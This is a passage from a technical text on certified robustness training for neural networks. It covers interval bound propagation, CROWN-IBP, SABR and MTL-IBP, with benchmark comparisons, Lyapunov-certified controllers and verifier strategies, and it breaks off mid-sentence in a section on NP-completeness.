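Training on IBP bounds at the full radius from the start often fails. A working recipe has several parts, each addressing a specific type of failure.

**Growing the radius.** At ε = 0 the intervals have no width, so the bound loss equals the ordinary loss. On the small network, the IBP bound at (1, 1) is 1.4 − 4ε and the true worst margin is 1.4 − 2ε. At ε = 0.1 these are 1.0 and 1.2, close enough for the bound to be a good guide for training. Gowal and colleagues therefore start at ε = 0 and raise it slowly, and their tests showed that this schedule is necessary. They often train up to a larger radius than the one they test, because the resulting networks perform better on new images.

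**Mixing in the ordinary loss.** Like a logic loss, the bound loss needs a counterweight that keeps the network accurate:

total loss = κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · bound loss

Gowal and colleagues lower κ from 1 to 0.5 during training so that the network first learns to classify. The final value of κ sets the balance between ordinary and certified accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues trained with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ending at κ = 0.5 gave 51.0 percent ordinary accuracy and 27.3 percent certified accuracy. Ending at κ = 0 raised certified accuracy to 29.2 percent but lowered ordinary accuracy to 41.6 percent.

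**Smaller starting weights.** In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) explained why the bounds are so loose at the start of training. When a layer adds up n inputs, positive and negative terms partly cancel, but the widths of their intervals add. A ReLU then halves the width on average. If w is the average size of a weight, each layer multiplies the width by n·w/2. With a common way of choosing the starting weights, this factor is √n/4. For layers with 100 inputs it is 2.5, so five layers widen the intervals about 98 times. For the largest layer in their experiments, with 32,768 inputs, the factor was 45. They instead draw the starting weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor 1.

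A ReLU that is off for the whole region has an output interval of zero width, so lowering the bound loss tends to switch units off. In the small network, a second gradient step like the one above lowers the upper limit of the second combination of x1 and x2 to −0.37. The second ReLU is then off throughout the region, and the example no longer changes that unit's weights. A network with too many such units has little capacity to tell classes apart. Shi and colleagues counter this with batch normalisation after every layer, which shifts and rescales the values so that intervals tend to centre on zero.

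Shi and colleagues also add two penalties to the loss while the radius ε grows. One penalises layers whose intervals are much wider than those at the input. The other penalises an imbalance between units that are always on and units that are always off. Both shrink to zero as ε reaches its final value.

Shi and colleagues measured what each part contributes by training a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255 with different combinations of the parts. Each run lasted 160 epochs, and the radius grew during 80 of them. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

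| Setup | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IBP | 42.9 | 30.6 |
| With batch normalisation everywhere | 46.2 | 33.0 |
| Also with the new starting weights | 45.4 | 32.4 |
| Also with both penalties | 48.3 | 34.4 |

Batch normalisation accounts for most of the gain. The new starting weights did not help by themselves, but removing them from the full recipe lowered certified accuracy by 0.8 points. The penalties depend on batch normalisation, because without it the network can satisfy the width penalty just by making all its outputs small.

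The full recipe took about 2.6 hours on one graphics card. An earlier method that trained for 2,000 epochs needed roughly twenty times as much computing and certified slightly fewer images.

### CROWN-IBP

Starting with a better bound can also stabilise the early phase. CROWN-IBP, from Zhang and colleagues, first runs IBP to bound every hidden value. It then replaces each undecided ReLU with straight lines and works backwards from the margin to the input.

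If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is never above the line u·(z − l)/(u − l). It is also never below α·z, for any α between 0 and 1. In the small network, the first ReLU is always on, so h1 = x1 + x2. The second has limits −1 and 1, so h2 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. Since the margin subtracts h2, the upper line is the relevant one:

m ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 − 0.6 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 1.1

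Within the region, the right-hand side is smallest at (0.5, 0.5), where it equals −0.1. This bound is still too low to be a proof, but it is much closer to 0.4 than IBP's −0.6 because x1 and x2 stay in the formula until the end, so their effects can cancel.

The backward calculation runs once for each class, so with ten classes it takes about ten times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network. Plain CROWN is far slower because it also runs this calculation for every hidden unit.

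During training, Zhang and colleagues blend the two bounds:

b = (1 − β) · IBP bound + β · CROWN-IBP bound

Any such average of two valid lower bounds is also valid. With β = 0.5, the small network's bound is −0.35. They usually lower β from 1 to 0 as the radius grows, so training starts with the tighter bound and ends with IBP. They suspect linear bounds restrict the weights too much at large radii. At the small radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, they kept β at 1 and reached 54.0 percent certified accuracy, compared with the 44.1 percent Gowal and colleagues reached with IBP.

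These scores are now mostly of historical interest, and even at the time they were hard to compare. For instance, Gowal and colleagues' 31.56 percent at 8/255 depended on an extra attack loss, and Zhang and colleagues reported 26.5 percent without it. In 2026, Kaulen and colleagues retuned the main methods with the same budget and search procedure and often found much better settings than the published ones. Differences of a point or two between older papers may therefore reflect tuning effort. Newer methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP combine bounds with attacks.

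Certified training still lowers ordinary accuracy. On shrunken ImageNet photos in 1,000 classes, Gowal and colleagues' network classified 16 percent of images correctly, compared with 51 percent after ordinary training, and was certified on 6 percent at a radius of 1/255. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, still describes the accuracy of certified networks as far from ideal. To improve it, he also trains the network to imitate the internal values of an attack-trained network, which is more accurate but much harder to verify.

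### Properties with "and" and "or"

The bound calculation is not limited to classification. IBP can bound any weighted sum of a network's outputs, so it can handle any single comparison between such sums. In a formula with several comparisons, each comparison becomes a number F that is positive when the comparison holds. "And" takes the smallest of these numbers, and "or" takes the largest.

Suppose that F1, F2 and F3 have guaranteed lower bounds of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9 over the region. All three are then at least 0.2 everywhere in it, so the bound for "F1 and F2 and F3" is the smallest of the three, 0.2. Taking the smallest adds no looseness. If the three bounds are exact, F2 equals 0.2 at some input where F1 and F3 are higher, so 0.2 is also exact for the combined formula.

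For "or", the largest of the parts' bounds is sound, since one part alone is enough. With the same numbers it is 0.9. But it can be very loose when different parts hold in different places. Take the aircraft rule that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. Let t run from −1 for an intruder far to the left to 1 for one far to the right, and suppose that

- strong left beats clear of conflict by 0.2 + t
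- strong right beats clear of conflict by 0.2 − t

At every t, at least one of the two leads is 0.2 or more, so the rule always holds. But each lead falls to −0.8 at one end of the range, so the bound for the "or" is −0.8. Splitting the range at t = 0 fixes this, because "strong right" leads by at least 0.2 on the left half and "strong left" leads by at least 0.2 on the right half.

A loose bound on an "or" can also harm training. The gradient of the largest bound raises one alternative over the whole region, so it might push the network toward a strong left turn even when the intruder is on the left, which the rule doesn't require.

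Logic losses can also be computed from bounds. Apart from DL2's constant for ties, the DL2 and QLL rules for "and" and "or" never lower the loss when a violation grows, so putting the highest possible violations into the formula gives an upper bound on the worst-case logic loss. In the aircraft example, DL2 multiplies the two violations to get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, although the true loss is zero for every input. If a DL2 loss computed this way is zero, a formula made of "≤" comparisons is proven to hold for every input in the region.

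### Controllers

General properties are well suited to control, because a controller often has only a few inputs and must behave well over their whole range. To prove that a controller steers a system to a target state, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that falls at every step. V can be a neural network trained together with the controller.

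The range of states is much larger than the tiny cube around an image, so the bounds need to cover it in pieces. Suppose a controller moves a state x to 0.8x, and V = x². For V to fall by at least 10 percent per step, 0.9x² − 0.64x² must not be negative, which is true for every x. Bounding the two terms separately with intervals gives a lower bound of −0.415 for x between 0.5 and 1, which is too loose to prove the requirement. For x between 0.9 and 1, the lower bound is 0.089, which proves the requirement there. A piece that touches x = 0 always has a slightly negative bound, so verifiers allow a small tolerance near the target.

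*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train on such pieces. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds like those above to compute a differentiable bound on the requirement over each box. The loss is the average of max(0, −bound) over all boxes. When training cannot push a box's bound above zero, the software splits the box and continues with the halves. Training also includes a loss on counterexamples found by attack. The approach builds on *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024).

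The requirement often includes an "or". A Lyapunov proof, for example, needs V to fall and the next state to stay inside the box only where V is below some level ρ. The verifier therefore checks that every state in the box satisfies "V falls and the next state is in the box, or V is at least ρ".

The usual alternative is to search for counterexamples, train on them and repeat. For a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, Li and colleagues report that a model trained on bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples, though this is a single comparison on a small system. Counterexample training can also work well. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) trained controllers on violations found by PGD, then verified them with α,β-CROWN. The certified set of starting states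 was up to 78 times larger than with a traditional method based on matrix inequalities, but they did not compare against training on bounds.

Random disturbances make the requirements harder to state. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train a function V for systems that should reach a goal without entering an unsafe area first. V must satisfy four conditions:

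- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 at every starting state.
- It is at least B in the unsafe area.
- It falls on average wherever the system is in neither the goal nor the unsafe area.

The system then reaches the goal safely with a probability of at least 1 − 1/B, so B = 20 guarantees 95 percent.

Kong and colleagues divide the range of states into cells and compute bounds on each condition in every cell. They add up the violations, each cut off at zero, as DL2 does for "and". If the total reaches zero, all four conditions hold throughout the range, and no separate verification is needed. An image classifier would still need it, because its training bounds cover only the regions around the training images. Kong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a given network satisfies the conditions with some margin, its loss approaches zero as the cells shrink, provided the bounds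 tighten as well.

Training splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbours that pass comfortably. For a pendulum, the new method needed 9,227 cells and took 423 seconds. An earlier method, which trains on samples and verifies afterwards, needed 49,306 cells but took 129 seconds. On a standard test system with three state variables, the new method finished in 11 minutes, while the earlier one ran out of memory. With five variables, the new method needed 342,208 cells and almost 32 hours.

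Kong and colleagues also trained controllers and certificates together for four systems with two or three state variables. All four reached the 95 percent guarantee. The hardest, a simplified tilt-rotor aircraft moving from near-hover to forward flight, took about 23 hours.

For larger systems, they replace the cells with random samples and adjust only the last layer of V. This took about a minute and a half for a million samples in a system with ten variables. The result is much weaker, because the four conditions may still fail on up to 0.013 percent of the sampled range, and the safety guarantee holds only if the conditions are also met there.

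## How tight the training bounds should be

For a fixed network, tighter bounds prove more inputs robust. But networks trained on tight bounds often have lower certified accuracy than networks trained on intervals, the loosest bounds in common use. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training. Zhang and colleagues had already encountered it with CROWN-IBP, which starts training with linear bounds but usually ends with plain IBP.

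### Tighter bounds, worse networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same small digit classifier with five kinds of bounds at a radius of 0.3. To measure tightness, they certified a normally trained network with each kind of bound at many radii and computed the area under the resulting curve, where a larger area means tighter bounds.

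| Bounds | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training (%) | Loss without jumps | Loss without strong curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8 | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | no | no |

The version of CROWN-IBP in this table keeps its linear bounds to the end of training. The four tighter methods all track how values depend on the input, and they differ mainly in how they handle undecided ReLUs. hBox uses a plain interval for those, while DeepZ and CROWN enclose them between two straight lines. IBP did best on five of the six combinations of data and network, and CROWN-IBP beat it by 0.7 points on the sixth.

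The capacity of the networks can't explain this. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, so with the same weights it certifies every input that IBP does. The best certified accuracy possible with hBox is therefore at least as high as with IBP. Yet on a network with five fully connected layers, training with hBox reached 57.0 percent, compared with 74.0 percent for IBP. Gradient descent must have failed to find the better weights that existed for hBox.

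### Jumps and curves in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues blame the shape of the loss. One of their examples is a network with a single ReLU and a single trainable constant w:

y = max(0, x + w) + 1, for x between −1 and 1

For any w between −1 and 1, the smallest possible output is 1, and IBP computes exactly that. CROWN replaces the undecided ReLU from below with a straight line, which is either 0 or x + w. It picks the line according to whether the interval for x + w extends further below zero or above it. If w is at most 0, CROWN picks 0 and the bound is 1. If w is positive, it picks x + w, and the bound is (−1 + w) + 1 = w. (CROWN is tighter than IBP on most networks, but not on every one.)

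So when w rises from 0 to 0.01, the bound drops from 1 to 0.01, although the network has hardly changed. The gradient does not reflect this jump. At w = 0.1 the slope of the bound is +1, so training slowly raises w, even though a small step down to 0 would lift the bound to 1. A large network can have a jump like this at every ReLU. The hBox bound also jumps where an undecided ReLU becomes always active. Jovanović and colleagues proved that the IBP and DeepZ bounds have no jumps.

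DeepZ has a different problem, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. Its lines have slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the limits of the ReLU's input, so the weights appear in a denominator. As the first layer's weights move along the gradient, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly, while DeepZ's change as a ratio of two polynomials. With five linear layers of 100 units, the degree of those polynomials could reach 5.4 billion. Real curves are much simpler than this upper limit allows, but a strongly curved loss has more places where gradient descent can get stuck.

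Each of the four tighter methods has at least one of the two faults, which fits the results, but many explanations would fit only five methods and two yes-or-no properties. An experiment by Jovanović and colleagues is more convincing. They widened every IBP interval before a ReLU by 1 on each side, which lowered certified accuracy to 80.0 percent. They then tried versions that widened the intervals by less but made the bounds jump as the weights changed. Certified accuracy was 81.8 percent with few jumps, 79.9 percent with a hundred times as many, and 57.0 percent with a thousand times as many. All the jumping versions were about equally tight, so the jumps alone must have cancelled the advantage of tighter bounds.

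Jovanović and colleagues tried a family of direct repairs to the tight bounds, but none of them beat IBP. For example, if CROWN always uses the line x + w, it no longer switches between lines, but a new jump appears where a ReLU turns off.

### Smoothing the loss

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) changed the loss rather than the bounds. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over many copies of the network, each with its weights shifted by small random amounts from a normal distribution.

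In the example with one ReLU, if the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1, the averaged bound is 0.85 at w = −0.1, 0.54 at w = 0, and 0.27 at w = 0.1. The jump has become a slope, and the gradient at w = 0.1 now leads towards the better region. Balauca and colleagues proved that the averaged loss is smooth as long as the original doesn't grow too fast, and that averaging makes bad local optima shallower. The effect depends strongly on the size of the shifts. On a small image classifier, a standard deviation of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

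Nobody can compute such an average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimated it in two ways. The more faithful one, PGPE, needs no gradients. It draws 128 random shifts, computes the loss with each shift added to and subtracted from the weights, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. The table shows a small network's certified accuracy in percent, measured with the same complete verifier for every run.

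| Data and radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

IBP performs best in every row with ordinary gradients, and CROWN does with smoothing. This is good evidence that the shape of the loss causes the paradox. But smoothed CROWN beats ordinary IBP training only at the two smaller radii. PGPE is also a crude optimiser, because 128 random directions approximate the full gradient poorly, and IBP did worse with it than with ordinary gradients in every row.

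RGS averages the gradients of two shifted copies and is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but it can't detect a jump as PGPE does. In the one-ReLU example, the slope at any copy is 0 or 1, so the average never points towards lower values of w. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this case, but RGS worked anyway. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training on IBP gave 45.4 percent certified accuracy, CROWN with ordinary gradients 53.2, and CROWN with RGS 54.9. Most of the gain over IBP came without any smoothing, so the paradox is weaker than its name suggests, at least for small radii.

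The remaining obstacle is that CROWN bounds take too much computation to train the seven-layer network most researchers use, which has 17 million weights. The best interval-based methods reach about 64 percent certified accuracy on it.

### What interval training does to the weights

Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives very loose bounds on an ordinary network, so it is surprising that training with it works at all. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) explains this with a ratio. The width of the smallest interval that contains all the network's outputs is divided by the width that IBP computes, so a ratio of 1 means IBP is exact.

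Without its ReLUs, the small two-input network has the margin (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) − 0.6 = 2·x2 − 0.6. Within a radius ε, this margin can change by at most 2ε, but IBP computes 4ε. The input x1 affects the margin along two paths with weights 1 and −1, which cancel, but IBP adds their sizes. The ratio of the true maximum change to the one IBP computes is therefore 0.5. The training step in the previous section changed the second ReLU's weights from 1 and −1 to 0.52 and −1.16, which raises the ratio to 0.72.

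For a linear network with two layers, Mao and colleagues proved that IBP is exact if and only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that none cancel. This is a severe restriction. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises both the cat score and the dog score, and brightening a second raises the cat score. If no weight is zero, the second pixel must also raise the dog score. With ten inputs and ten outputs, there are 100 signs for the effect of each input on each output, and only 19 can be chosen freely.

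Random weights are far from meeting this condition. The ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of a layer's width, about 0.056 for 500 units, and it shrinks exponentially with depth. Multiplying all the weights by a constant doesn't change it, so the smaller starting weights of Shi and colleagues make the intervals narrower but no more exact. Training on IBP does change the ratio, which Mao and colleagues measured in a four-layer network for CIFAR-10.

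| Radius | Training | Accuracy (%) | Ratio | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD attack | 81.2 | 0.001 | – |
| 2/255 | SABR | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| 2/255 | IBP | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
| 8/255 | PGD attack | 69.3 | 0.007 | – |
| 8/255 | SABR | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| 8/255 | IBP | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

At 8/255 the intervals are almost exact, so Gowal and colleagues' compute-intensive solver could certify hardly any images that IBP had missed. But training for such tight intervals lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images. At 2/255, IBP training gives clean accuracy 18 points lower than training on attacks does, and it doesn't reach the best certified accuracy either. IBP-R uses intervals only as a weak penalty. With a tightness ratio of only 0.033, it reached 62.0 percent certified accuracy on the same network, so near-exact intervals aren't necessary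 for provable robustness.

Some of the accuracy loss may be unavoidable with intervals. Mao and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Matthew Mirman and colleagues that IBP can't be precise for functions that fold back on themselves. The simplest example is |x|, which a network can compute as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). For x between −r and r, the true range is 0 to r, but IBP gives 0 to 2r, however small r is. But Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it as closely as desired and has nearly exact IBP bounds. The two results are compatible because the 2020 result allows a small error. The 2020 result also doesn't show that training will find such a network.

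Narrow layers also loosen the bounds. Suppose a large image depends on only 100 numbers, and a linear network compresses it to those numbers and then restores it perfectly. Mao and colleagues proved that, for a random choice of compression, the IBP intervals are about 64 times as wide at the output as at the input, while the best possible intervals would be about 8 times as wide. They have since checked all their proofs by computer in Lean. In their experiments, wider networks achieved higher certified accuracy. For SABR on digits at radius 0.3, making the seven-layer network four times wider raised it from 93.38 to 93.85 percent. Adding layers helped only up to seven.

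### SABR: a small box around an attack

If intervals over the whole region restrict the network too much, one can compute them over a part of it. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, do this with a method called SABR, short for Small Adversarial Bounding Regions. For each training example, it works as follows:

1. Run a PGD attack to find a bad input within the radius ε.
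2. Choose a smaller half-width λ·ε, with λ between 0 and 1.
3. Place a box of that half-width around the bad input, and shift it if necessary so that it lies inside the original region.
4. Run IBP on the small box and compute the loss at the resulting bound.

In the small network at (1, 1) with radius 0.5, the attack finds (0.5, 0.5). With λ = 0.2, the SABR box has half-width 0.1, and its center has to move to (0.6, 0.6) to keep the box inside the region. Both inputs then lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Their sum is at least 1 and their difference at most 0.2, so the margin is at least 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the loss is about 0.60. The true worst-case margin is 0.4, with a loss of 0.51, while IBP on the whole region gave a margin of −0.6 and a loss of 1.04. For any λ, the SABR bound here is 0.4 − λ. Training on attacks corresponds to λ = 0, and IBP training to λ = 1.

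The smaller box helps more in a deep network. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers widen the intervals 10 to 100 times, and that the final width grows faster than linearly with the size of the input box. A box a tenth as wide therefore has much less than a tenth of the effect on the loss.

Müller and colleagues also compared networks trained with different methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. After IBP training, only 26 percent of the ReLUs were active on a typical image, compared with 36 percent after SABR and 37 percent after attack training. SABR's gradient also agrees much better with that of the ordinary prediction loss, so improving robustness interferes less with learning to classify. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way, was 0.81 for SABR with λ = 0.05 and 0.56 for IBP.

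### MTL-IBP: averaging two losses

De Palma and colleagues showed that a much simpler combination works about as well. Their MTL-IBP loss is a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss:

loss = (1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss

In the small network, the attack loss is 0.51 and the IBP loss is 1.04, so with α = 0.5 the MTL-IBP loss is about 0.78. A similar method, CC-IBP, averages the margins instead of the losses. The attack margin of 0.4 and the IBP margin of −0.6 average to −0.1, which gives a loss of 0.74.

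De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses "expressive" if a single setting moves it continuously from the attack loss to the loss from guaranteed bounds. SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP are all expressive, and they argue that this property matters more than the exact formula. Müller and colleagues had motivated SABR as a more precise estimate of the worst-case loss, but when De Palma and colleagues varied α, the values that gave the best estimates of the worst-case loss did not necessarily give the best networks. α and λ seem better understood as controls for how strongly training favours networks that are easy to verify.

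### Why the proof has to come afterwards

Unlike the plain IBP loss, the SABR and MTL-IBP losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss. If the attack on the small network stops early, at (0.75, 0.75), the SABR box around that point gives a margin of at least 0.5, although the true worst margin in the region is 0.4.

The error can also hide a real violation. If the constant is −1.1 instead of −0.6, the small network isn't robust, because its worst margin is −0.1. But if the attack stops at (0.8, 0.8), SABR with the same box size computes a margin of 0.1, which looks like a proof of robustness. A verifier that checked the whole region would find the violation.

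These methods therefore give up the guarantee during training and rely on a verifier to provide it for each test image afterwards. That verifier has to be much stronger than IBP. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with the published settings. On the network trained with the SABR settings, CROWN alone certified 46.3 percent of the test images, while the original researchers had reported 62.8 percent with a complete verifier. But after plain IBP training, Müller and colleagues found little difference between the results of IBP and those of a complete verifier.

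The best setting thus depends on the verifier. As Müller and colleagues reduced λ from 1, the share of images that IBP could certify fell quickly. The share that a complete verifier could certify rose at first, because the networks became more accurate, and fell only once they became too hard to verify. De Palma and colleagues recommend a larger α for a weaker verifier. Some of these networks are still hard to verify, even for the best verifiers, and the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe included a problem set named after "challenging certified training".

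### How large the gains are

The large, steady improvements reported for SABR and its successors came from comparisons in which each research group tuned its own method and quoted older results for the others. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, put the main methods into one library, corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, and tuned all the methods systematically. Nearly every method improved, and the old ones often improved the most. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lead of MTL-IBP over IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 0.47 points in the literature to 0.13. At 2/255 it shrank from 10.4 points to 8.4 but remained large.

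A single pair of clean and certified accuracies can mislead even after careful tuning, because each method can trade one for the other. At 2/255, the tuned MTL-IBP network had a higher certified accuracy than the original one (64.4 against 63.2 percent) but a lower clean accuracy (78.8 against 80.1 percent). Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared fronts, the sets of results for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. For each method and data set, they tried 300 settings with an automatic search, estimated certified accuracy with bounds that are quick to compute, and ran a complete verifier on the best candidates.

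The table compares results from the literature with one point from each new front. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. Tiny ImageNet contains small photos in 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: earlier | CIFAR-10, 2/255: retuned | CIFAR-10, 8/255: earlier | CIFAR-10, 8/255: retuned | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: earlier | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
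| IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 71.4 / 55.5 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 52.6 / 35.1 | 25.9 / 17.9 | 34.2 / 20.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 76.8 / 59.9 | 46.3 / 33.4 | 55.1 / 33.8 | 25.6 / 17.9 | 32.4 / 20.7 |
| SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 82.0 / 64.1 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 28.9 / 20.5 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 80.0 / 64.0 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 55.3 / 34.5 | 37.6 / 26.1 | 39.8 / 30.5 |

Kaulen and colleagues conclude that recent progress is far smaller than the literature suggested. This is clearly right at radius 8/255, where all four methods contribute points to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP do best at high clean accuracy, and SABR and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. The conclusion is less true at small radii. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR's lead over IBP in certified accuracy grew from 2.6 to 8.1 percentage points after retuning.

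At the small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP are on the combined front. SABR is better at high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy. For example, in another pair of settings on Tiny ImageNet, SABR reaches 42.1 percent clean and 27.4 percent certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reaches 39.8 and 30.7 percent. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 the difference is small.

At 2/255, the best settings for retuned CROWN-IBP kept a substantial share of the linear bounds to the end of training. Its certified accuracy was about 4 points higher than IBP's, and its clean accuracy was also higher. At 8/255, the best share was close to zero. In the smoothing experiments, too, tight bounds helped only at small radii.

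All of these numbers are somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is usual in the field, to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on separate images, the whole front at 2/255 was worse for every method.

Progress at 8/255 may need a different kind of network. Müller and colleagues report that SortNet, an architecture whose design limits how much its outputs can change, had higher clean accuracy than SABR at this radius and a certified accuracy of 40.4 percent, compared with 35.1 percent for SABR. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limit at this radius.

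### Learning from an attack-trained network

De Palma's 2026 method, mentioned in the previous section, uses an attack-trained network as a teacher for a certified network with the same architecture. The student is trained with the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for differences between the values in its last hidden layer and the teacher's.

The penalty has to be robust to attack, so it uses the same mixture as the loss. Suppose the teacher's value for one unit is 1.0 on the unaltered image. The student's value is 0.8 on the attacked image, and IBP bounds it between 0.2 and 1.6 over the whole region. With α = 0.1, the mixed bounds are 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.88. The penalty is the larger of their squared distances from 1.0, about 0.07.

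De Palma trained each network six times, and the table gives the average results in percent. ImageNet64 consists of ImageNet photos reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Data and radius | Clean, CC-IBP | Clean, with teacher | Certified, CC-IBP | Certified, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8 | 81.6 | 63.5 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1 | 55.2 | 34.9 | 35.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3 | 43.9 | 26.5 | 27.6 |
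| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 13.6 | 14.1 |

The gains are modest, and at 8/255 the change in certified accuracy is within the noise. The students have much lower clean accuracy than their teachers. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, one teacher classified 88.2 percent of unaltered images correctly and its student 81.6 percent. But the verifier could prove only 1.2 percent of the first 500 test images robust for the teacher, compared with 64.4 percent for the student. A teacher with ordinary training gave worse results, so the student seems to benefit from the teacher's robustness as well as its accuracy.

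Tuning alone can achieve nearly as much on CIFAR-10. The retuned SABR network at 2/255 had 82.0 percent clean and 64.1 percent certified accuracy, about the same as De Palma's student networks, although it was chosen from 300 settings and his figures are averages over repeated runs. On Tiny ImageNet, the students have 1.8 points more clean accuracy than a retuned SABR network with about the same certified accuracy.

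## Verifying the trained network

Networks trained on attacks, or with SABR or MTL-IBP, still need a verifier to supply the guarantee, one test image at a time.

### Cheap steps first

Li and colleagues describe the order that α,β-CROWN usually follows:

1. Attack. PGD runs from many starting points at once. A single violating input settles the case, and the run stops there.
2. Bounds. If the attack finds nothing, the verifier computes one guaranteed lower bound on the margin over the whole region. A positive bound proves the property.
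3. Exact search. Otherwise the verifier cuts the problem into smaller pieces and bounds each one, reusing the limits on hidden values from step 2. It also keeps attacking inside the pieces, because violations are easier to find in a small piece.

Some steps take much longer than others. On one of the CIFAR-100 classifiers (photos in 100 classes) in the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN typically needed about 1 second to find a counterexample, 2 to 4 seconds for the easiest proofs, and about 19 seconds for most other proofs.

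Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple in the same competition. It runs an attack and computes two kinds of linear bounds, without any search. According to Ladner and colleagues, it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, on a machine without a graphics card (GPU). It found 85 percent as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN, but only 27 percent as many proofs. These shares depend heavily on the choice of problems. SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems on malware classifiers, but it proved nothing on CIFAR-100, because the benchmark's designers had already removed every image that plain CROWN could verify.

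Running a fast verifier before a slower one can help even when neither is exact. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) combines two sound but incomplete verifiers on a handwritten-digit classifier. One uses linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. The other uses semidefinite programming, which is usually tighter and much slower. The slow verifier alone took 156 minutes and certified 22 percent of the images. Running the fast one first, and the slow one only on the images still uncertified, took 72 minutes and certified 36 percent. One sound proof is enough to certify an image, so adding a verifier can never lower the verified rate. The increase was large here partly because the slow solver often failed to converge.

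### Why exact search can take so long

To check a claim that a ReLU network has a violating input in some region, it is enough to know which ReLUs are on and off at that input. Each max(0, z) then becomes either z or 0, so the whole network becomes linear, and a linear program can quickly determine whether a violating input with that on/off pattern exists. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, use this argument to show that deciding whether a violating input exists is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a computer can check quickly. The paper that introduced Reluplex had used the violating input itself as the evidence. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) argues that this doesn't work without a limit on how many digits the input may need.

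The problem is also NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would solve every other problem in NP fast. The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula joins many clauses such as "a or b or not c" with "and", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The ReLU

max(0, c − a − b)

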